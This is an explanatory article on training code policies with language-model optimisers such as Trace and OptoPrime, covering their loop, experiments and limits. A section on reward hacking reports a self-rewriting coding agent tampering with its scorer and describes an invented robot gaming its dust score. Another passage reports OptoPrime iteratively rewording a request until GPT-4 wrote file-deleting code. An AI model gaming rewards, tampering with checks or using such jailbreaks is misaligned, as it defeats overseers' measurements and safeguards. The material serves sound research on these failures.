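# Optimising agents written as code with language models: how edits are proposed and accepted, and how reward can mislead them

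## What it means to train an agent by editing its code

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a number measuring how well it does. Its policy is the rule that picks its actions. Researchers usually store the policy in the weights of a neural network and train it by adjusting those weights over many trials. But the policy can also be an ordinary computer program that takes an observation and returns an action, which is called a *code policy*. A language model can train a code policy by reading the program and a record of what happened when it ran, then rewriting some of the code.

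At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, meaning whatever part of the environment's state it can sense, and returns an *action*. The environment changes and returns a *reward*, a single number. One run of this exchange, whole or cut short, is a *rollout*. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

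A code policy for a cleaning robot (an invented example) can be this short:

```python
def policy(obs):
    if obs["dust_here"]:
        return "vacuum"
    if obs["nearest_dust"] is not None:
        return "move_" + obs["nearest_dust"]   # e.g. "move_north"
    return "move_forward"
```

The observation `obs` contains whether there is dust under the robot, the direction of the nearest visible dust, and the weight of dust in the bin. This version of the program does not use the weight.

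### Why gradients do not work on programs

Gradient descent works on a neural network because a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the expected score, and calculus shows which way to change all the weights at once to improve the score. By contrast, the cleaning program's two conditions cannot be partly swapped, so there is no intermediate program whose score would show whether swapping them helps. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) gives this discreteness as the reason program search cannot use the gradients that neural policies rely on. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) add in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the score can vary irregularly between neighbouring programs, so trying small changes also works badly.

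Numbers inside the code are a partial exception. A numerical optimiser can tune a threshold or a gain, though this leaves the branches and loops unchanged. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that having a language model guess these constants wastes trials.

A score alone is not much help with those because, as Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) point out in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, a single scalar result gives no direction for improvement. If the robot collects 12 grams out of 40, you can't tell from that result which line to change. A log of the robot pushing against the same wall from step 200 onwards makes the line much easier to find, provided the reader knows something about walls and code. Language models can draw on a fair amount of knowledge about both, and the whole approach relies on that knowledge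 to replace the gradient.

### History

The idea of a policy as a program predates language models. In 2018 Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched a small special-purpose language for a program that imitated the network. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues had a language model write Python programs for robots from plain-English commands, without seeing a score for any of them. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places it at the start of the line of work in which language models write policies. In separate work, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), by Yang and colleagues, showed a model its earlier attempts with their scores and asked for a better one. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, repeatedly rewrote and scored programs for mathematics and algorithms, and Cheng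 and colleagues' Trace library applied a related loop to agents. By 2026 coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code could open the files, run the simulator and study the logs on their own.

### What code gains and what it loses

The most obvious benefit is that people can read the result. Verma and colleagues' program for the car's accelerator has access to 29 sensors but uses only two. It aims for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the track's centre line and a slightly lower one otherwise. Readability also helps when the task changes. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) adapted a controller for a falling liquid film from five jets to ten by changing a handful of constants, including the delay, from 11 steps to 8, and the gain, from about 0.35 to 0.28. However, "readable" is mostly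 the designers' own judgement. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning such programs, leaves testing with human readers to future work.

Code policies can also need far fewer environment steps than conventional reinforcement learning. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave Codex a small grid puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door. Codex reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement-learning method. The margin was much smaller on a two-legged walking task, where Codex needed 529,773 steps and the conventional method PPO needed 633,333. Codex could read the simulator's source code in these runs, but its programs still solved every grid puzzle in the set without that access. Step counts leave out the cost of running the language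 model, which Garnier and colleagues report as about $12 per task with Codex. With equal simulation budgets and no access to the simulator's hidden state, their programs matched or beat the best neural policy on 10 of 13 flow-control tasks.

Code is weakest at perception. The line `if obs["dust_here"]` assumes that something else has already found the dust, and nobody knows how to write good if-statements that recognise dust in raw camera pixels. Liang and colleagues' robot programs call separate object detectors. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, treats this gap between symbolic code and a continuous, noisy world as the central bottleneck for robots. Extra raw measurements did not help in Garnier and colleagues' experiment. When they gave the coding agent diagnostics from the whole flow field around a cylinder, its best controller scored −0.33, worse than the −0.12 it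 had reached with the ordinary sensors.

Agents written as code are also weak at fine motor control. On simulated running and hopping tasks learned only from recorded data, Zhang and colleagues' programs averaged 59.9 points, while the best conventional method averaged 80.6.

### The loop

*Learning Beyond Gradients*, an essay on using coding agents for training, describes the same cycle of state, action, feedback and update as in deep reinforcement learning, except that the update changes software instead of network weights. In full, the cycle has five steps.

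1. **Run.** The current program acts in the environment for one or more rollouts.
2. **Collect feedback.** The system records the score and usually more: error messages, a sentence of advice, or an *execution trace*, which is the record of the steps the program ran and the values they produced.
3. **Propose an edit.** The *optimiser*, a language model or a coding agent built on one, reads the program and the feedback and writes a changed version.
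4. **Validate and score.** A *validator*, a set of automatic checks, rejects programs that crash or break the rules. Fresh rollouts give the survivors a score.
5. **Apply the acceptance rule.** This rule decides whether the edit replaces the current program, joins a stored collection of versions, or goes no further.

Any of these steps can be very simple. An acceptance rule may be to always keep the newest version, and a validator may check only that the code runs. Garnier and colleagues built one of the more thorough systems. It keeps a ledger of every controller tried, including the invalid ones, and the coding agent rereads it before each new proposal.

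Before the loop starts, a person has to define the environment, the available observations and actions, and the score. These must stay the same while the program changes, or scores from different rounds can't be compared. The person also chooses the starting program, the functions the optimiser may edit, how much of each rollout it receives, how many rollouts inform each edit, the checks, the acceptance rule and the budget. Garnier and colleagues allow changes only to the controller's source code, and count even rollouts that the agent abandons early against the budget.

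Choices about the starting program, such as how its code is divided into functions, can decide how well the optimised program performs. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, asked an optimiser to improve programs for two public data-science contests, starting either from one large editable function or from several small ones. On one contest, the best program from the several-function start beat 86.6% of submissions, against 72.7% for the single function. On the other, the single function did better, with 75.6% against 54.6%. The researchers suspect that having to guess at such choices explains why, in a survey they cite, only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation.

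### When the score rises and the floor stays dirty

Return to the invented cleaning robot. Its designer scores it by the grams of dust that pass through its suction inlet during a rollout of 1,000 steps. The room holds 40 grams, and vacuuming lifts one gram per step. The program above clears the room and scores 40. The optimiser then proposes two new lines at the top:

```python
    if obs["bin_grams"] >= 10:
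        return "open_bin"
```

Suppose the robot gathers its first 10 grams in 120 steps, then repeatedly tips them onto the floor and vacuums them up again. Each cycle takes 11 steps, so the remaining 880 steps allow 80 cycles, and the score is 10 + 80 × 10 = 810. The other 30 grams are never collected. An acceptance rule that keeps the higher score will keep this edit, which may have begun as a sensible attempt to stop the bin from overflowing.

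The number of grams that pass through the inlet is a *proxy score*, which the loop optimises in place of what the designer wants, a clean floor. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score in a way that defeats its purpose. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that reward hacking can persist despite a lot of engineering effort, because in many domains nobody can write down the true objective exactly.

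Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the invented case, the proxy gives the first program 40 and the second 810, but the first removes more dust (40 against 10). The paper's own example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is harmless, because that proxy never reverses the true ranking. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because that proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

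Safe proxies are rare in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every possible one, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, safe pairs that meet neither condition always exist. A code search tries finitely many programs, but the designer does not know in advance which ones, so this result is little help in practice. Hackability is only a possibility, however, and as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, it does not settle whether the policy that the search ends up with is good or bad.

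Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

### Overfitting, exploiting the score, and tampering

A program with a high score and poor real performance can have one of three faults, and they need different remedies.

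A program may fit only its training conditions. A cleaning program that hard-codes a route around the training room earns its score legitimately there but runs into furniture in another room. Zhang and colleagues' key-and-door program succeeded every time with a view of 7 by 7 squares and never with a view of 5 by 5, because the code assumed the 7-by-7 format. One revision, without any new rollouts, restored its success rate to 100%. Nie and colleagues describe a subtler form, which they call meta-overfitting. Their optimiser's successive edits produced machine-learning pipelines that fitted the training data increasingly well but generalised worse, even though each round trained its model from scratch. A *held-out test* exposes this fault by scoring the program on seeds, tasks or tests that play no part in writing or selecting edits.

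The same test cannot detect a program that exploits a badly chosen score. The dust-tipping robot will tip dust in every room and score highly in all of them. A different measurement, such as the grams of dust left on the floor at the end, exposes the problem, and so does a person reading the two added lines. The fix is to change the score, though the new score will also be a proxy.

Tampering raises the reward without doing the task. A Python program that shares memory with its scorer might overwrite the dust counter with a million, or replace the room with an empty one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, has actually tampered with its scoring by removing the markers its scorer relied on. Defences either isolate the program or check it for forbidden operations. Before running any generated code, Liang and colleagues reject import statements, calls to `exec` and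 `eval`, and names that begin with a double underscore. Garnier and colleagues discard any controller that alters the reward, reads hidden simulator variables, or copies the environment to look ahead.

Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and ordinary exploitation imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the environment's state. For code policies, a workable distinction is that a tampering program influences its score by some means other than the actions it returns. The dust-tipping program was ordinary exploitation, because it influenced its score only through the actions it returned, all of which were permitted.

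## Trace and OptoPrime: the agent's code as a computational graph

Trace is a Python library that records how a program arrived at its result, so that a language model can use the record to improve the program. Cheng and colleagues released it in July 2024 with OptoPrime, an optimiser that turns the record into a prompt and asks a language model for new code.

Trace is modelled on PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. A PyTorch user writes a network and a loss function, and the library computes how the loss depends on every weight. With Trace, the user provides an ordinary program and a source of feedback. An if-statement has no useful derivative, so Trace records which functions ran, on what inputs, and with what results, as a programmer would want when debugging. It stores these as a *computational graph*, in which the nodes are values or functions and arrows lead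 from each input to whatever the program computed from it.

### Marking what may change

The programmer decides what goes into the graph with two wrappers. `node` wraps a value, such as a number or a prompt, and `bundle` wraps a function. Setting `trainable=True` on either one makes it a *parameter*, meaning something the optimiser may rewrite. The cleaning robot from the previous section might look like this in Trace, slightly simplified:

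```python
@trace.bundle(trainable=True)
def policy(obs):
    """Choose the robot's next action from its observation."""
    return "move_forward"

@trace.bundle()
def step(action):
    """Carry out the action and return the next observation."""
    return simulator.step(action)

for i in range(30):                      # 30 rounds of training
    obs = trace.node(simulator.reset())
    for t in range(10):                  # one rollout of 10 steps
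        obs = step(policy(obs))
    optimizer.zero_feedback()
    optimizer.backward(obs, feedback=simulator.score_as_text())
    optimizer.step()                     # rewrite policy
```

`bundle` stores the function's source code and its docstring, the plain-English description under the function's name. If the function is trainable, its source code also becomes a node, with an arrow to every result the function produces. In this rollout, one piece of code therefore has arrows to ten actions. A recurrent neural network has a similar graph because it applies the same weights at every time step.

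Everything inside a bundled function counts as a single step, so the programmer sets the graph's level of detail. Bundling the whole program as one function gives a graph with almost no information, while bundling every addition hides the useful parts among trivial steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest bundling the operations an engineer would draw as boxes on a whiteboard. If the programmer bundles the two branches of an if-statement separately and leaves the condition unbundled, the graph contains only the branch that ran, and the optimiser has no evidence that the other exists.

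When a bundled function crashes, Trace ends the graph at that point, and the error message can serve as the feedback. Programmers can therefore turn a rule into feedback by writing a check that raises an exception when the rule is broken, such as whenever the robot opens its bin. This is useful because language models sometimes ignore constraints that appear only in the prompt.

### The problem in symbols

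Cheng and colleagues call the general problem *Optimization with Trace Oracle*, or OPTO. An OPTO problem is a tuple

(Θ, ω, 𝒯),

where Θ is the set of possible parameters, ω is the context, and 𝒯 is the *trace oracle*, which runs the program. In each round the optimiser picks a parameter θ from Θ, and the oracle returns

τ = (f, g),

where f is feedback on the output and g is the graph of the run. For the cleaning robot, θ is the source code of `policy`, f might be "Score: 12", and g contains the ten observations and the ten actions. The context ω is a fixed text that explains how to read the feedback. A score of 12 means one thing if ω is "maximise the score" and the opposite if ω is "minimise the loss". The graph can change shape between rounds, for instance when a new policy finishes early.

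Without the graph g, the optimiser would be doing black-box search, trying one program after another and seeing only the result of each. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the graph makes these problems tractable, but they concede that it helps only if it adds information beyond the reward. If the graph doesn't show why the score was low, the problem is as hard as it would be without the graph.

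The Trace paper defines a solution as a parameter θ that some judge (a person, an algorithm or another model) can verify from θ itself, the context ω and the feedback f. The judge does not use the graph. If the context is to maximise the grams of dust passing through the inlet, the dust-tipping program of the previous section is a valid solution, even though it is a reward hack. A detailed graph might help an optimiser find it sooner.

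### Passing feedback backwards

`backward` links the feedback on the output to the parameters that influenced it. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a three-line calculation:

a = bar(x)
y = a + b
z = a × y

Here x is trainable and starts at −1, b is fixed at 1, and `bar` is a function whose docstring describes it only as "negative scaling". Running the program gives a = 2, y = 3 and z = 6. The feedback is "Output should be larger."

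Trace starts at the output and works backwards, reaching each node only after everything computed from it.

1. At z, Trace collects z and its parents a and y. It sends the set {z, a, y}, together with the feedback, to both parents.
2. At y, it adds y's parents, a and b, to what y has received. It sends {z, y, a, b} and the feedback to both of them.
3. At a, two messages are waiting, one from z and one from y. Trace merges them, adds a's parent x, and sends {z, y, a, b, x} and the feedback to x.
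4. x and b have no parents, so the pass ends.

x receives only the *minimal subgraph*, which consists of every step on a path from x to the output, plus the direct inputs to those steps. If the program also logged its battery level, the subgraph would not include the log, because z does not depend on it. If a hundred-step calibration routine produced b, the subgraph would include b = 1 but not the routine, because changing x cannot affect the routine.

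For a graph with N nodes, each with at most W connections, the procedure takes O(WN² log N) time and O(WN) extra memory. Each of the N nodes may have to merge W subgraphs of up to N nodes each, which takes about WN log N operations. Back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, takes O(WNd²) time and O(d) memory, where d is the largest dimension of the tensors involved. In practice Trace's overhead is negligible because the merging only handles references to values already in memory, though Cheng and colleagues expect trouble with millions of nodes.

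They also prove that messages of this size are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the parameter is a binary number with k digits, and the program checks the digits against a secret number in an arbitrary order. The feedback is, for example, "the 7th check failed". An optimiser that knows which digit the 7th check examined can flip it. If it doesn't know the order of the checks, there are 2ᵏ possible numbers to search. A message describing the order grows with the number of checks, so no fixed-size summary works for every program.

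### How far the analogy with back-propagation goes

Trace and back-propagation both run the program forwards, then send messages backwards in the same order, then update the parameters. In Trace, each node sends its parents subgraphs. If it sent them gradients multiplied by the local derivatives instead, the backward pass would be ordinary back-propagation.

Unlike a gradient, which gives each weight its own direction to move in, the minimal subgraph contains no direction. Every parameter receives the same unaltered feedback, "Output should be larger". The language model has to work out what that implies for x, and it may get it wrong. There is also no equivalent of a step size. Cheng and colleagues say they do not know how to define one rigorously, although they expect it to matter when the feedback is noisy.

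*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) criticises OptoPrime for not stating explicitly how each component should improve. Its own method passes back a compact statement of this, one node at a time, and scored higher than OptoPrime on two sets of reasoning questions. But a language model writes the statement at every node and could make a mistake each time, whereas OptoPrime passes on recorded values and has a model interpret them once, at the end.

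Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They optimised prompts with written feedback and, in some runs, deliberately included wrong answers in it. With real gradients this should ruin the result, but they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of three datasets. Training for 100 steps on 30 questions would normally cause overfitting with gradient descent, but it caused none here. Their explanation is that the edits mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or answering in the right format, and took little from any particular question.

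It isn't obvious that this carries over to code. They ran their own procedure only on prompts, though they group Trace with the methods they criticise. A robot controller written from misleading hints would presumably move the arm the wrong way, and no general good habit would correct that.

### From graph to prompt

OptoPrime presents the minimal subgraph to the language model as a debugging exercise. For the three-line calculation, the prompt contains the following.

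| Heading in the prompt | Content in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Code | a = bar(x), y = add(b, a), z = mul(a, y) | The recorded steps, written as a short program |
| Definitions | `bar` does negative scaling, and so on | Docstrings of the functions |
| Inputs | b = 1 | Values the model cannot change |
| Others | a = 2, y = 3 | Intermediate results |
| Output | z = 6 | The result that received feedback |
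| Variable | x = −1 | What the model may change |
| Feedback | "Output should be larger." | The feedback, word for word |

The "code" here is the graph written in the style of a program, and it can differ from the real program. Cheng and colleagues chose this format because language models have been trained extensively on reading and debugging code.

The answer takes a few lines of arithmetic. If `bar` scales its input by a negative number, and an input of −1 gives 2, then the number must be −2, so bar(x) = −2x. Substituting,

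z = −2x(−2x + 1) = 4x² − 2x.

At x = −1 the slope is 8x − 2 = −10, so making x smaller makes z larger. Setting x = −2 gives z = 16 + 4 = 20. Someone who saw only "x = −1" and "Output should be larger" would have had no reason to decrease x rather than increase it, and increasing x to 1 would have reduced z to 2. A larger jump to x = 2, though, would have raised z to 12. A language model can make large jumps as easily as small steps, which is part of why a step size is hard to define.

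The inference depends on the docstring, because OptoPrime shows the model descriptions of the fixed functions but not their source code, even though Trace records it. If the docstring had wrongly said that `bar` squares its input and doubles the result, the printed values would have fitted equally well (2 × (−1)² = 2), and the model could not have noticed the mistake.

The model must reply with its reasoning and a new value for each variable it proposes to change. When the variable is a function, the new value is a complete definition with the same name and inputs. All the parameters go into one prompt, so the model can change several of them together.

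### Every readable suggestion takes effect

OptoPrime applies any suggestion it can extract from the language model's reply. It does not run the new program or compare scores first, so a bad edit immediately replaces a good program. The edit is repaired only if the next rollout goes badly and the feedback prompts a fix. Wang and colleagues consider a test on separate examples essential before any update. The section on AgentOptimizer and POLCA covers systems that accept edits by score.

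A score test can accept a false instruction, as Melcer and colleagues found with logic puzzles about who is lying. The correct answer for some characters is "unknown", but models give that answer too often. In one run, a language model acting as critic produced feedback wrongly stating that a particular puzzle had a definite answer, and the optimiser turned this into an instruction that such puzzles always have one. Accuracy rose because the model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong. The false instruction passed even though that run tested its prompts on separate questions before accepting them.

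OptoPrime can also keep an optional memory, which adds earlier parameters and their feedback to the prompt. Memory matters most when the feedback explains little. Cheng and colleagues had OptoPrime set two green-light durations at a simulated crossroads, with the estimated delay to traffic as the only feedback. The score for one pair of durations is not much help until there is another to compare it with, and OptoPrime did well on this task only with memory switched on. With memory, it soon became competitive with SCATS, an established traffic-control heuristic. Memory also lets the model return to an older version after a bad edit, but does not require it to.

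OptoPrime follows whatever feedback it receives. Conference slides by Cheng and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Over six iterations, a plain request for code that deletes someone's files became a request for a story about a hacker, and the target model, GPT-4, then wrote the code.

### Battleship

Most of the experiments used GPT-4-0125-Preview, a model from early 2024. The results are useful for comparing methods that used the same model, but they are out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

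The main comparison is with OPRO, the method from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO works from earlier attempts and their scores, without a record of how the program ran. Cheng and colleagues extended it slightly to accept written feedback as well as scores.

In Battleship, a player fires at squares on a hidden board to find ships. The agent had two trainable functions. `reason` reads the board and produces a plan, and `act` uses the plan to pick a square. Both started almost empty, with docstrings explaining the symbols for hits, misses and unknown squares. After each shot, the optimiser received the result (hit or miss), or an error message if the code had crashed, and then rewrote the functions. Cheng and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times for 20 iterations each and tested the programs on new random boards.

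After one iteration, `reason` picked the first unknown square. By the second, it preferred squares with many unknown neighbours, and by the eighth, it gave extra weight to squares next to a hit. The agents levelled off at about 60% of ship squares hit, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the luck of finding a ship. According to Microsoft Research, OPRO reached less than a third of Trace's performance.

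A hit or a miss is a single bit of information, so GPT-4 must have drawn most of this strategy from what it already knew about Battleship rather than learning it from scratch. The feedback was still useful for indicating that the current code was inadequate, and the graph for locating where the code chose a square.

The published code also has a flaw. The version of `act` from iteration 8 scores every unknown square except the one `reason` proposed, which it uses only when no other unknown square is left. If `reason` finds the best square on the board, `act` will fire somewhere else. Comparing scores over many games might have exposed this, but testing each edit with one shot could not, because a poor choice of square sometimes hits and a good one often misses.

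### The robot arm

The hardest test used a simulated Sawyer robot arm with three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck to a goal, and picking up a puck and placing it at a goal. The code policy received positions and the state of the gripper, and returned four numbers, three for movement and one for opening or closing the gripper. It began as a function that always returned zeros. Cheng and colleagues ran 30 iterations, each with one rollout of at most 10 steps and one edit, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. Within a seed, every training rollout began from the same position. They tested the resulting programs from 10 other starting positions.

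The published snapshots of the pick-and-place program are easy to follow:

- At iteration 1, the arm moves to the goal and ignores the puck.
- At iteration 5, the program goes to the puck and closes the gripper, then heads for the fixed point (0.09, 0.95, 0.12), apparently copied from the feedback. This is overfitting in its plainest form, since the goal is elsewhere in other rooms or set-ups.
- At iteration 10, it reads the goal's position from the observation, but it opens the gripper as soon as it starts to carry the puck.
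- At iteration 13, it keeps the gripper closed and succeeds.

Apart from comments and layout, only one digit changed between the iteration-10 and iteration-13 programs. The 0 that opened the gripper became a 1. An optimiser given only a failed attempt and a total score would have had to guess where that digit was. The model's written reasoning had identified the gripper as the problem in the iteration before the fix.

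OptoPrime with memory did best across the tasks. OPRO solved the reaching task at first but got worse as it continued. On the pushing task, it roughly matched OptoPrime without memory. When Cheng and colleagues hid the trace from OptoPrime, its success rate dropped sharply and became less stable.

The drop in that last result combines the effect of losing the graph with the effect of losing very good hints. At every step the simulator also produced advice in plain English, such as "Moving to [-0.07 0.68 0.12 0. ] now is a good idea." OptoPrime read this advice from the intermediate values in the trace, so hiding the trace hid the advice too. The comparison with OPRO is fairer on this point, because Cheng and colleagues added the step-by-step advice to OPRO's feedback.

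Microsoft Research describes training in dozens of episodes as a 1,000-fold improvement over reinforcement learning, which usually needs tens of thousands. The advice also complicates this comparison, because it often specified where to move next, while a conventional learner receives a numerical reward at each step.

The averages for pushing and pick-and-place are less impressive than they look. A given seed usually ended with a success rate near 0 or near 1, so a rising average mostly means that more seeds had found a working program. The simulator's descriptions of these two tasks were also too vague, and none of the language-model optimisers worked until Cheng and colleagues added a sentence explaining the goal, for example that the robot should push a puck to a goal position.

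OptoPrime's prompts were also much longer, at 7,101 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in the first iteration against 470 for OPRO. Even after 30 iterations, OPRO was still behind OptoPrime after 10. A simpler numerical test used 30 randomly generated calculations like the one with x and z. OptoPrime matched Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, when it had the graph, but struggled without it. The only feedback was that the output should be larger or smaller, with no hints, so this test is the cleanest evidence that the graph itself helps.

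### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning question, from sorting words to following who swapped which object. On this benchmark, OptoPrime trained a small question-answering program built around a language model. It could edit the program's prompt template, the function that inserts the question, and the function that extracts the answer from the model's reply. The baseline was COPRO, the prompt optimiser in DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls. COPRO could edit only the prompt.

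Each task had 15 training examples and 5 validation examples, and in this experiment Cheng and colleagues did keep the version that scored best on the validation examples. COPRO used all 20 examples for training. OptoPrime's programs averaged 59.5% on the test questions, against 55.3% for COPRO and 41.6% for the unoptimised program. When the starting prompt asked the model to reason step by step (*chain of thought*), OptoPrime averaged 78.6%, COPRO 71.6% and the unoptimised program 70.4%.

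Much of OptoPrime's advantage came from formatting. The scorer accepted only exact matches, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of DSPy's zeros are answers in the wrong format. With chain of thought, COPRO scored 0% on two tasks and 0.4% on a third, where OptoPrime's programs scored 46%, 90% and 74%. Without those three tasks, the published scores average about 80% for OptoPrime and 81% for COPRO. The experiment is a good reason to let an optimiser edit the answer-extraction code, which people otherwise write by hand, but it is weak evidence that OptoPrime writes better prompts.

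### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient analogy more literally. It asks a language model to criticise the output, then works backwards through the graph to the parameters, asking at each step how the earlier values should change in light of the criticism. A final call rewrites each parameter using the criticisms collected for it. A graph with n arrows can need n extra calls per update, whereas OptoPrime needs one call in total.

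Cheng and colleagues ran both methods on TextGrad's own evaluation code, with GPT-4o as the optimiser. The times include testing as well as training.

| Task | OptoPrime | TextGrad | OptoPrime, minutes | TextGrad, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning exam questions | 86.6% | 86.1% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| College physics questions | 94.1% | 93.1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.6% | 53.2% | 12.2 | 19.5 |
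| Counting objects | 89.4% | 89.2% | 55.9 | 142.9 |
| Sorting words | 71.6% | 72.0% | 82.5 | 211.1 |
| School mathematics | 82.5% | 82.4% | not given | not given |

Accuracy is nearly the same except on the graduate-level questions. Cheng and colleagues say OptoPrime is about three times faster, but the times in the table give ratios between 1.6 and 2.6. None of these tasks involves an agent acting over many steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about code policies.

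Editing parameters together can prevent conflicting changes. Suppose a program should return True when exactly one of two tests passes, and both currently pass. Changing either input so that its test fails would fix the output. But if two separate calls each change one input, with no information about the other change, both tests fail and the program still returns False. OptoPrime avoids this by using a single prompt, but one call must then interpret the whole graph.

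### Limits

The most serious limit is the size of the graph. A ten-step robot rollout gives about 30 operations, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that OptoPrime could handle thousands, because the prompt would be too long for a model to read or reason about reliably. Noisy environments make this worse, since the optimiser would need to see several rollouts at once. Models have improved since 2024, but long traces remain a research problem. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) cuts them down to the steps that caused a failure before requesting an edit. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes two ways such optimisers fail: they misunderstand the structure of the problem, or they make mistakes while carrying out the solution. A graph can help a model understand the structure, but the model can still make arithmetic mistakes.

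A function that changes an object in place breaks Trace's graph because the old and new versions share a node, so the programmer has to copy the object first. The original library could not handle parallel programs or bundled functions that call themselves. OptoPrime works only with text, which rules out neural-network weights, images and large databases. Microsoft Research's January 2025 release of *Trace* added support for programs written with asyncio, Python's system for running tasks concurrently, and included OPRO and TextGrad as alternative optimisers. The same developers now maintain the library as OpenTrace.

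Cheng and colleagues expect feedback design to become as important as loss function design is in deep learning, but they leave open how to do it. Their robot received advice at every step, and their Battleship agent played a game that GPT-4's training had already covered. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) used Trace to write programs that play Atari games. The next section discusses how much of a rollout the optimiser needs in that setting.

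## Programs that play Atari games: how much evidence each edit needs

A game of Pong lasts thousands of steps, too many to fit in a prompt, whereas a ten-step rollout of a robot arm fits easily. Before a language model can improve a Pong program, someone therefore has to decide how much of the game to show the model. Kuang and colleagues at Stanford faced this problem with three Atari games in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper. In 2026 the same four researchers joined a larger team, Nie and colleagues, to study this choice alongside two others that engineers usually make by guesswork.

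### Objects instead of pixels

Neural policies for Atari games usually learn from the pixels on the screen. Kuang and colleagues instead gave their programs a list of objects, using a tool called OCAtari. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built the tool by having agents play while a colour filter tracked the objects on screen, then working out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held each object's position. The programs read the ball's position, size and velocity from this list, so they don't have to recognise the ball. The list leaves out fixed scenery, including the walls that the ball bounces off.

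The Pong policy has two trainable functions. One predicts the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, and the other uses the prediction to choose up, down or stay. The policy for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, has a third function between these two that decides where the paddle should go. The Space Invaders policy has one function for shooting, one for moving, and one that combines the two decisions.

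The Pong prediction function initially returned the ball's current height. The best version extends the ball's path in a straight line and reflects it at the walls. Suppose the ball is at x = 80, y = 100, and moves 4 units right and 8 down per step. It reaches the paddle at x = 140 after 15 steps, when y would be 220 without a wall. The bottom wall is at 190, so the program reflects the overshoot of 30 and predicts 160.

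In each round, OptoPrime rewrote the functions using the trace of one rollout and some written feedback. The traces had to fit into Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt, so Kuang and colleagues capped them at 400 steps for Pong, 300 for Breakout and 15 for Space Invaders. A step lasts four frames, at about 60 frames a second, so the caps allow roughly 27 seconds, 20 seconds and one second of play. The Space Invaders cap is presumably so low because every alien is a separate object in the trace.

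In each round, the program also played a much longer game of about 4,000 steps. The optimiser saw only a message based on the game's score, not its trace. Kuang and colleagues call these messages *staged feedback* because the wording depends on the score band. A Pong program with zero points or fewer gets its score and advice to position the paddle better. Above 0 but below 19 points, the message adds encouragement and how many points the program still needs. At 19 points or more, it says the program has nearly won.

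### The scores

The table compares the best programs with two neural methods, PPO and the older DQN, and with human players. Times are in brackets.

| Game | Code policy | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.59 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.47 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.67 |

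Pong ends when one side reaches 21, so the code policy's score there is perfect. Each game's score comes from the best program in a series of 20 rounds, which appeared in round 11 for Pong, round 20 for Breakout and round 10 for Space Invaders. The long games used for feedback were apparently also used to pick the best program. If so, the scores do not come from a held-out test.

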